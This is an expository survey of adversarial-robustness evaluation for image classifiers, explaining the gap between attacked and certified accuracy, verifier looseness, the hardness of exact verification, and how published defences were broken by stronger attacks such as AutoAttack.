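# The Gap Between Attacked and Certified Accuracy: Loose Verifiers or Vulnerable Networks?

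## Attacked accuracy, certified accuracy and the value between them

A neural network can label a photograph correctly and mislabel an almost identical copy, even one that no person could tell from the original. Researchers call the mislabeled copy an adversarial example. A network is robust at an input, for a given size of change, if no change of that size or smaller leads to a wrong label. The natural score for a network is the share of test inputs at which it is robust.

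The share of inputs with no adversarial example is hard to compute, because infinitely many altered images surround each original. Researchers instead estimate it by running an attack, which searches for adversarial examples, and counting the inputs where it finds none, or by running a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists, and counting the proofs. The attack's count can be too high but never too low, since the search may miss an adversarial example, while the verifier's count can be too low but never too high, since it may fail to prove a true statement. For many networks the two counts are far apart, and researchers cannot tell from the size of the gap which count is off.

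### The setting

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every resulting number z. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A unit is active when its z is positive and inactive otherwise. If the state of every unit is held fixed, the network is a linear function.

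The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to each input coordinate. The allowed inputs around x form a box, {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}, called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change at once by up to a tenth of the full range. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also requires the altered image to stay within the valid pixel range, as most evaluations do. Over a small box, many units are always active or always inactive. A unit is unstable if its input is positive at some points in the box and negative at others, and unstable units cause nearly all the difficulty in verification.

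For a true label y and a rival label j, the margin at x′ is the score of y minus the score of j. The network is robust at x if every margin is positive throughout the box. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) formulates verification as finding the smallest margin over the box and all rival labels, then checking its sign.

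An attack tries to push that minimum below zero by finding a bad point. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the reference attack for methods that use gradients. It starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient of the classification loss L with respect to the input, moves every coordinate by a step α in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box (the operation Π) and repeats:

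x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)) )

An attack succeeds if its search finds a point that the network mislabels, and one run of the network confirms this. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but they did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

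People also use attacks and verifiers to train networks. Adversarial training fits the network to adversarial examples that an attack finds during training. Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, or a mixture of such a bound and an attack loss.

A verifier computes a provable lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input is robust and the verifier certifies it. If the bound is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be positive. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on certifiable networks, therefore defines a verifier as a program that either establishes robustness or returns "unknown".

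A sound verifier never certifies a vulnerable input. A complete verifier also decides every input, given enough time, while an incomplete one may leave robust inputs uncertified. Incomplete verifiers typically replace each ReLU with a simpler convex region that contains it, and the triangle relaxation is the best-known example. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the incomplete method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which only passes lower and upper bounds from layer to layer. Tjeng and colleagues stopped their complete verifier after twenty minutes per input, and they note that a complete verifier with any time limit behaves like an incomplete one.

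### Dividing the gap

For one network, one ε and a test set of n labelled inputs, let C be the set of inputs the verifier certifies, R the set of inputs the network classifies correctly at every point of the box, and S the set of correctly classified inputs the attack fails to break.

- A sound verifier certifies only robust inputs, so C ⊆ R.
- An attack breaks an input only by producing an adversarial example, and robust inputs have none, so R ⊆ S.

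Dividing the three sizes by n gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

Equality can hold at either end. The bounds meet when the verifier proves everything that is true and the attack finds everything that exists.

Every correctly classified input now falls into one of three groups: broken by the attack, certified by the verifier, or undecided. The undecided inputs are those in S but outside C, so their share of the test set is the gap between attacked and certified accuracy. Some of them have an adversarial example that the attack overlooked, and these are missed attacks. The rest are robust, and the verifier was too loose to prove it. Hence

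attacked accuracy − certified accuracy = missed attacks + verifier looseness,

with both terms on the right measured as shares of the test set. No approximation enters here, and there is no third cause.

For example, Tjeng and colleagues examined a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their complete verifier settled all 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1. PGD and an earlier incomplete verifier had already produced the results below, except for the split of the undecided images, which required the complete verifier.

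| Group | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 402 | 4.02% |
| Broken by PGD | 501 | 5.01% |
| Undecided, with an adversarial example (missed attacks) | 71 | 0.71% |
| Undecided, but robust (verifier looseness) | 567 | 5.67% |
| Certified by the earlier verifier | 8,459 | 84.59% |

Attacked accuracy was 90.97% and certified accuracy 84.59%, a gap of 6.38 points. The true robust accuracy was 90.26%, so verifier looseness made up nearly nine tenths of the gap and the PGD figure was close to correct. One digit classifier with 400 hidden units cannot establish the proportions for larger networks, but it does show that a verifier can be loose and an attack can miss adversarial examples on the same network, so neither bound can be assumed to equal the true value. Without a complete verifier, there would have been no way to tell which of the 638 undecided images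 were robust. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call robust but uncertified inputs false negatives and note that an incomplete verifier cannot identify them.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs can produce both kinds of error. Take the origin as the test input and set ε = 1, so that x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. The two hidden units receive

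z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

The true class has a constant score T, and the only rival class scores ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), which makes the margin

T − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

The margin at the origin is T, so the network classifies the origin correctly when T is positive. Both units are unstable because z₁ and z₂ each range from −2 to 2.

The margin is smallest where the sum of the two ReLUs is largest. If both units are active, the sum is z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁. If only the first is active, it is x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is active, it is x₁ − x₂. Each of these is at most 2. If neither unit is active, the sum is 0. The sum reaches 2 at every point of the edge x₁ = 1, so the exact minimum margin is T − 2.

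The minimum is 0.5 when T = 2.5, so the input is robust, but −0.1 when T = 1.9, which makes it vulnerable.

Interval bound propagation fails to certify the robust version. It allows both ReLUs to reach their maximum of 2 at once, which gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. No single input can do this, because z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and z₂ only when x₂ = −1. A verifier that treats the units separately does not account for this conflict.

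An attack can miss the adversarial points of the vulnerable version. The points with a negative margin form a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1 that covers about 2.6% of the square, so ten uniformly random guesses all miss it about 77% of the time. PGD searches much better than random guessing, but it can also miss. If all ten guesses miss and the interval bound certifies neither version of the network, both count as undecided, although only one is robust.

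### What each number belongs to

True robust accuracy depends on the network, the radius and the test set, while attacked accuracy also depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks, which had full access to the network, and more than 64% against transfer attacks, which did not. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the network's true robust accuracy, but the higher one is of little use because the lower one is tighter.

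Certified accuracy likewise depends on the verifier. On one MNIST network with an upper bound of 48% on robust accuracy, Maleki and Adibi report that a verifier based on semidefinite programming (a slow but fairly tight kind of convex relaxation) certified 22% of inputs on its own. When they ran a faster linear verifier first and the semidefinite one only on the remaining inputs, the certified share rose to 36%. Combining sound verifiers is valid because each input needs only one proof. The gap shrank from 26 points to 12 with no change to the network, so looseness had accounted for at least 14 of the 26.

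All three accuracies depend on ε and the test set. A larger box contains the smaller one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, and at ε = 0 it is the ordinary test accuracy. The gap between attacked and certified accuracy means very little if certified accuracy is measured on the first thousand test images and attacked accuracy on all of them. The inequalities between the three accuracies are exact for the test set used, but estimates for the wider population of images also carry sampling error. *Lipschitz Thinking* therefore calls certified accuracy on a finite test set an estimate.

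Papers use "robust accuracy" for all three quantities, so a reader needs to check whether an attack or a proof produced a given figure. Tjeng and colleagues call the true value "adversarial accuracy". Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", or just "robust accuracy", although other papers keep the word "empirical" for results against attacks. Many papers report errors instead of accuracies, in which case an attack gives a lower bound and a verifier an upper bound. For the MNIST network above, Tjeng and colleagues list errors of 9.03% from PGD, 9.74% from exact verification and 15.41% from the earlier verifier.

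#### Gaps between different networks

People often use the same name for the gap between the best attacked accuracy that any network has reached on a benchmark and the best certified accuracy. The first usually comes from adversarial training, and the second usually comes from a different network trained to be easy to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* names both kinds of network in its title. This gap combines verifier looseness and missed attacks with a real difference between the functions the two networks compute, because training for easy verification may reduce accuracy.

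Suppose network A holds the record for attacked accuracy and network B the record for certified accuracy, on the same test set and at the same ε. The gap between the records is at least as large as B's own gap, because A's attacked accuracy is no lower than B's, and no larger than A's own gap, because B's certified accuracy is no lower than A's. As an invented example, let A have 70% attacked and 10% certified accuracy, and B 45% and 40%. The records then differ by 30 points, while the gap is 60 points within A and 5 within B. A tighter verifier might shrink A's gap a great deal, but that depends on how robust A is, which can't be determined from the 30-point gap between the records.

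#### Randomised smoothing

Certificates from randomised smoothing apply to another function altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base network f and build a smoothed classifier g, whose answer at x is the class that f returns most often when one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then the answer of g stays the same within an ℓ2 (straight-line) distance of

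R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The probabilities have to come from sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The theorem assumes nothing about f and implies little about f near x. A small region of wrong answers close to x hardly changes p_A, so g can be certified at x while f has an adversarial example nearby. Two-class linear classifiers are an exception, because Cohen and colleagues prove that f and g are identical in that case. Their headline result, 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.5, is for g, so subtracting it from the attacked accuracy of f would compare two different classifiers. The norm also matters, because for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest ℓ∞ box inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 has a radius of only about 0.0013.

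### Why exact answers are expensive

Everything above would matter little in practice if a program could quickly compute the exact minimum margin of any network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no such program is likely to exist. They claimed that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, a problem that covers the search for an adversarial example. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a method that solves them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

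The argument for hardness turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input coordinate, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 minus its coordinate. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

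which equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clauses. Its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for the network question would also solve 3-SAT fast.

Inputs are real numbers, so the NP-completeness proof has to rule out values like 0.4. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original construction for this did not work and replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the argument, which has to show that every "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues had offered the input itself, without showing that a suitable input can always be written in few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once the pattern is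 fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether any allowed input fits. The hand-solved example applied this procedure to its four cases.

The repaired proof also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded, but NP-hard when it is unlimited, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness questions for ReLU networks are coNP-complete, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows the same for verifying that a property holds at every allowed input. This means that "no" answers have short proofs, and one altered image is enough to show that a network is vulnerable. Nobody knows whether every robust network has a comparably short proof of its robustness, and if NP and coNP differ, as most researchers expect, some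 do not.

No polynomial-time method can eliminate either cause of the gap in general if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. Under this assumption, every polynomial-time attack misses an adversarial example on some network, because an attack that never missed would decide the NP-complete question. By the same reasoning, every sound polynomial-time verifier fails to certify some robust input. Approximation may not help much either. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to the nearest adversarial example within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons. That proof covers the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates, and does not automatically carry over to the ℓ∞ box.

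These results all concern the worst network that anyone could construct, and networks trained on data may be much easier to verify. In the worst case, n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in each network that Katz and colleagues studied. They still proved several properties of these networks, which were early prototypes for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. For one input, they found that the smallest radius at which an adversarial example appears is between 0.025 and 0.05. We therefore cannot infer from NP-completeness whether a particular undecided image is robust, or how long it would take to find out.

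## Why attacks miss adversarial examples

PGD uses only the slope of the loss at its current point. It therefore finds an adversarial example only if an uphill path leads to one from the starting point, the steps are large enough and there are enough of them to follow that path, and the computed slope is correct. Each of these conditions has failed in published evaluations, and some of those evaluations overstated robust accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

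### Bad starts and short searches

The hand-solved two-ReLU network is vulnerable when T = 1.9. Its margin, 1.9 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is negative only in a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1. The diagonals cut the square of allowed inputs into four equal triangles, and PGD behaves differently in each.

| Random start | Active ReLUs | Direction of each step | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
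| Right triangle | Both | x₁ rises | The edge x₁ = 1, adversarial |
| Top triangle | First only | x₁ and x₂ rise | The corner (1, 1), adversarial |
| Bottom triangle | Second only | x₁ rises, x₂ falls | The corner (1, −1), adversarial |
| Left triangle | Neither | None | The starting point, correctly classified |

In the left triangle both ReLUs output 0, so the margin is 1.9 everywhere and the gradient is zero. PGD therefore never moves from a starting point there. A single run fails a quarter of the time, and ten runs from independent random starts all fail with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Restarts help only when the flat region is small. If it covered 99% of the box, all ten starts would land in it about 90% of the time.

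The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that PGD takes enough steps. With ten steps of length 0.1, no coordinate can move by more than 1, but the box is 2 wide. A run that starts in the top triangle at x₁ = −0.5 stops at x₁ = 0.5, where the margin is still 0.4. PGD now fails from about 45% of the square, so ten restarts all fail about once in 2,800 attempts. Twenty steps would be enough from any start outside the flat triangle.

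In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues repeated more carefully a published CIFAR-10 evaluation that had also used ten steps of a tenth of the radius. The defence was an ensemble of networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, and its published accuracy was 48.4% at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%.

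Accuracy under PGD levelled off at 10%. To attack the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues used the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from a misclassified image well outside the allowed box and follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original. Accuracy fell to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions. The remaining images were therefore not robust, and PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that existed.

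### Step size

A step size that is too small wastes the budget, as noted above, and one that is too large can make the search repeatedly overshoot a peak in the loss. The best step size differs between networks, but evaluators often copy theirs from an earlier paper.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on adversarially trained networks for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes. The loss tended to level off below the value a better search reached, regardless of step size. They concluded that the number of steps is a poor indicator of an attack's strength.

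Their replacement, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box, and adds momentum from the previous move. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving it resumes from the best point so far.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Replacing the loss with one they designed lowered the average accuracy under Auto-PGD to 48.53%. On average, changing the loss lowered accuracy several times as much as changing the step rule.

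### Saturated loss

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The softmax function first converts the class scores z into probabilities p that add up to 1, and the loss is −log p_y for the true class y. Its gradient with respect to the input is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the rival classes i.

If the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, p_i is close to 0 for every other class, and all the terms in the gradient are nearly zero. In exact arithmetic this would have little effect on PGD, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero gives PGD no direction to move in.

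The two-ReLU network also shows this if we multiply both of its scores by 100. The higher score stays higher at every input, so no label changes and the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But a margin of 1.5 becomes 150, which makes the rival's probability about 10⁻⁶⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to 0, so PGD starting from a point with that margin does not move and never reaches the strip of adversarial points.

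Defensive distillation, a training method, reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the drop to unusually large scores going into the softmax. They shrank the scores, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and could then make the network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class of their choice by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they reached 100% with three new attacks.

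The problem recurred with a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 that had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. When Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on it, its accuracy fell only to 79.67%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack alone gave a much better estimate of its accuracy under attack, and other attacks eventually reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

An attack can avoid the softmax by working on the margin itself, but an extreme rescaling could in principle still cause trouble. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference of scores:

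DLR = −(z_y − highest rival score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all scores by a constant scales the top and bottom of the ratio by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the ratio either.

### Masked and random gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable, and found several mechanisms that cause it.

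Some defences contain an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards and used a smooth approximation of the encoding only when computing the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). At ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the published accuracy of thermometer encoding was 50% on its own and 80% with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy above 30%, so the encoding made the network less robust.

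A network's gradients can also be correct but describe the loss only over a tiny distance. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero, so the loss jumps whenever the set of winners changes. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near clean images and found flat stretches separated by jumps, even for changes of 0.1%. They averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image to recover the overall slope. The adversarially trained version's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

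Other defences add randomness when they classify. One resizes and pads each image by a random amount. Its designers tested it with an attack on 21 fixed combinations of resizing and padding, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack fitted those combinations too closely. They drew new random transformations at every step and followed the average gradient, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

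Very deep computations also hinder gradient-based attacks, because gradients shrink towards zero or blow up as they pass back through many operations. PixelDefend runs a long optimisation to make an image more likely under a generative model, then classifies the result. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole procedure as impractical. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradient and cut the accuracy of a PixelDefend-protected network on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

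An attacker can also work without gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA, which draws a random vector of +1s and −1s, moves the whole image slightly along the vector and then slightly against it, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two margins. It averages many of these estimates before each step. SPSA needs many more runs of the network than PGD, but it works when no derivative exists.

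Attacks sometimes missed adversarial examples for reasons other than masking. One ImageNet defence placed a denoising network in front of the classifier, and its designers tested it on adversarial images generated for the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues repeated that test and measured 75% accuracy. They then ran ordinary PGD on both networks together, which was possible because the combined network was fully differentiable, and accuracy fell to 0%.

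Athalye and colleagues list warning signs that can be checked without designing a new attack: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling succeeds where gradients fail, or accuracy stops falling before it reaches 0% as the radius grows. Tramèr and colleagues checked for the last sign in a defence with nearly 40% reported accuracy on ten classes at ε = 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that radius lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give them all one label, so it can be right on only about a tenth of a balanced test set, and the reported attacks must have missed adversarial examples for about another 30% of the images.

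### Published figures that fell

Uesato and colleagues define a network's "obscurity" to an attack as the amount by which the attack understates the network's worst-case loss. If the loss counts errors, obscurity is the part of the gap between attacked and certified accuracy that comes from adversarial examples the attack missed. Several re-evaluations between 2017 and 2020 showed that this part can be large.

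The earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), tested ten detectors from seven papers, which try to flag adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten by adapting the attack's loss function to each one, and many failed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use.

Uesato and colleagues tested five defences, four of which they expected to be weak, and accuracy under attack fell to 10% or less for those four. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen later defences and got past all of them.

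| Defence | Test | Claimed | Corrected | Decisive change to the attack | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | Search without gradients | Uesato and colleagues |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system | Uesato and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | Search without gradients | Uesato and colleagues |
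| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Average over the randomness | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Smooth backward pass | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients averaged over noise | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Removal of an unstable final layer | Tramèr and colleagues |
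| Diverse ensemble | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Longer search, then new starting points | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixing the input with other images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% | PGD through the mixing step | Tramèr and colleagues |

The "claimed" figures from Uesato and colleagues come from rerunning the original evaluations under common conditions, which is why PixelDefend starts at 75% here and at 46% in the work of Athalye and colleagues. The last defence in the table held up only because it was built on a robust, adversarially trained network. That network scored 42.5% without the mixing, so the mixing added almost nothing.

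Athalye and colleagues examined the uncertified defences at one conference that claimed this kind of robustness, so their figure of seven out of nine is a fair measure for that conference. The other two samples are less representative of defences in general, because Uesato and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate particular ideas. Evaluation practice also changed between the studies. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any defence papers in 2017 included an attack designed for the defence, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Most of their thirteen defences had been tested with such an attack but still failed against stronger ones. The stronger attacks used techniques that were already well known, and Tramèr and colleagues blamed the evaluation method rather than a lack of tools.

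### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid failures caused by badly chosen settings. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is the familiar attack without its step-size problem. It takes 100 steps and was the strongest component against randomised defences.
- **Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** covers networks that saturate cross-entropy. It is a targeted attack, meaning that it tries to push the image into one particular class, and it makes a separate attempt for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
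- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the label instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. It also tries nine target classes, and it can succeed on some networks with masked gradients.
- **Square Attack** uses random search and reads only the network's output scores, so masked gradients have no direct effect on it. It makes 5,000 queries.

The next table gives accuracy under each attack for four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, at ε = 8/255 or the almost identical 0.031.

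| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| The 2019 network that saturates cross-entropy | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| A 2020 defence with a published 31.4% | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

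An evaluator who used only the cross-entropy attack would have been about right for the first network but wrong by 89 points for the last. FAB found no adversarial examples on the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack did best. The DLR attack was the most dependable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while the other three each trailed by 59 to 89 points on their worst network.

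AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic networks, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein also tested six randomised networks, three of them at two radii. Accuracy fell in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven. The sample covers models from 35 papers and is much broader than the earlier ones, but it leaves out models whose designers did not reply or could not provide them.

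AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples. On the k-winners-take-all network, it reduced accuracy only to 18.50%, while Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% on a network of the same design with an attack built for it. The two teams may have tested different trained copies, since they list different published figures (52.4% and 50.0%), but that would hardly explain a gap of 18 points. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate this kind of tailored attack. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence.

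### One network under stronger and stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues released their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network so others could attack the same weights. They reported 46% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, and Croce and Hein list the published accuracy as 47.04%. Auto-PGD with an untargeted DLR loss and five restarts reduced accuracy to 46.03%, and untargeted FAB reduced it to 45.41%. Targeted versions of these attacks reduced it to 44.28% and 44.75%, respectively. Accuracy under AutoAttack's four attacks combined was 44.04%.

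From 47.04%, attacked accuracy fell by a total of 3 points, or 300 of the 10,000 test images. The best single attack came within 24 images of the combined result, even though FAB and Square Attack search quite differently from PGD. This makes another large drop unlikely, but agreement between attacks does not prove that the images surviving all of them have no adversarial examples.

Like Mądry's network, the other leading networks in Croce and Hein's study lost little accuracy. Of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested at 8/255, the ten with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack lost at most 4.58 points from their published figures, and the most robust ones all used variations of adversarial training. Five other networks ranked well above Mądry's by their published accuracies of 57% to 69%, but AutoAttack reduced them to between 27% and 37%, below Mądry's.

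Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to adversarial training, which works only if the attack used in training can find adversarial examples efficiently and so favours networks that attacks can search. On a network they trained by Mądry's method, accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Their explanation also accounts for the failures of thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all. Both were combined with adversarial training, but the attack used in training was too weak against the altered network for the training to help much.

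Even ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee good gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 90.57% under both versions of Auto-PGD but 88.56% under Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

Certified accuracy limits how many adversarial examples an attack can have missed. In Croce and Hein's study, the MNIST network with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack came from certified training, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its published attacked accuracy was 96.38%, which AutoAttack reduced to 93.96%, leaving a gap of 0.64 points. Adversarial examples missed by the original attack therefore accounted for at least 2.42 points of the original 3.06-point gap, whereas verifier looseness caused most of the gap on the small network of Tjeng and colleagues.

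### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is now the standard test, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, ranks its entries by their accuracy under it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, in four categories that differ in dataset, norm and radius. The CIFAR-10 category at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, with an average accuracy under attack of 53.44%. The most robust of them reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

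The leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, is 31 points above the 44.04% of Mądry's network, and missed adversarial examples alone are unlikely to explain a difference that large. It is harder to say how close 75.28% is to the network's true robust accuracy. AutoAttack's settings are public and fixed, so designers can test many versions of a network against it before publishing one, and this may favour networks on which AutoAttack happens to do badly.

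Researchers also shorten the test to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) evaluates models on a quarter of the test images, leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the RobustBench figures for the same models. The difference matters little when every model in a comparison is tested the same way, but the accuracies are not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

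Accuracy under fixed-step PGD also depends heavily on the attack's configuration, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, a family that includes FAB, with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

Training with weak attacks can produce fragile networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for R-FGSM, which trains on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step after a random start. The resulting CIFAR-10 networks had 43.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255 and 0.00% at 12/255. Networks trained with another fast method had 40.23% at 8/255 but 28.04% at 12/255.

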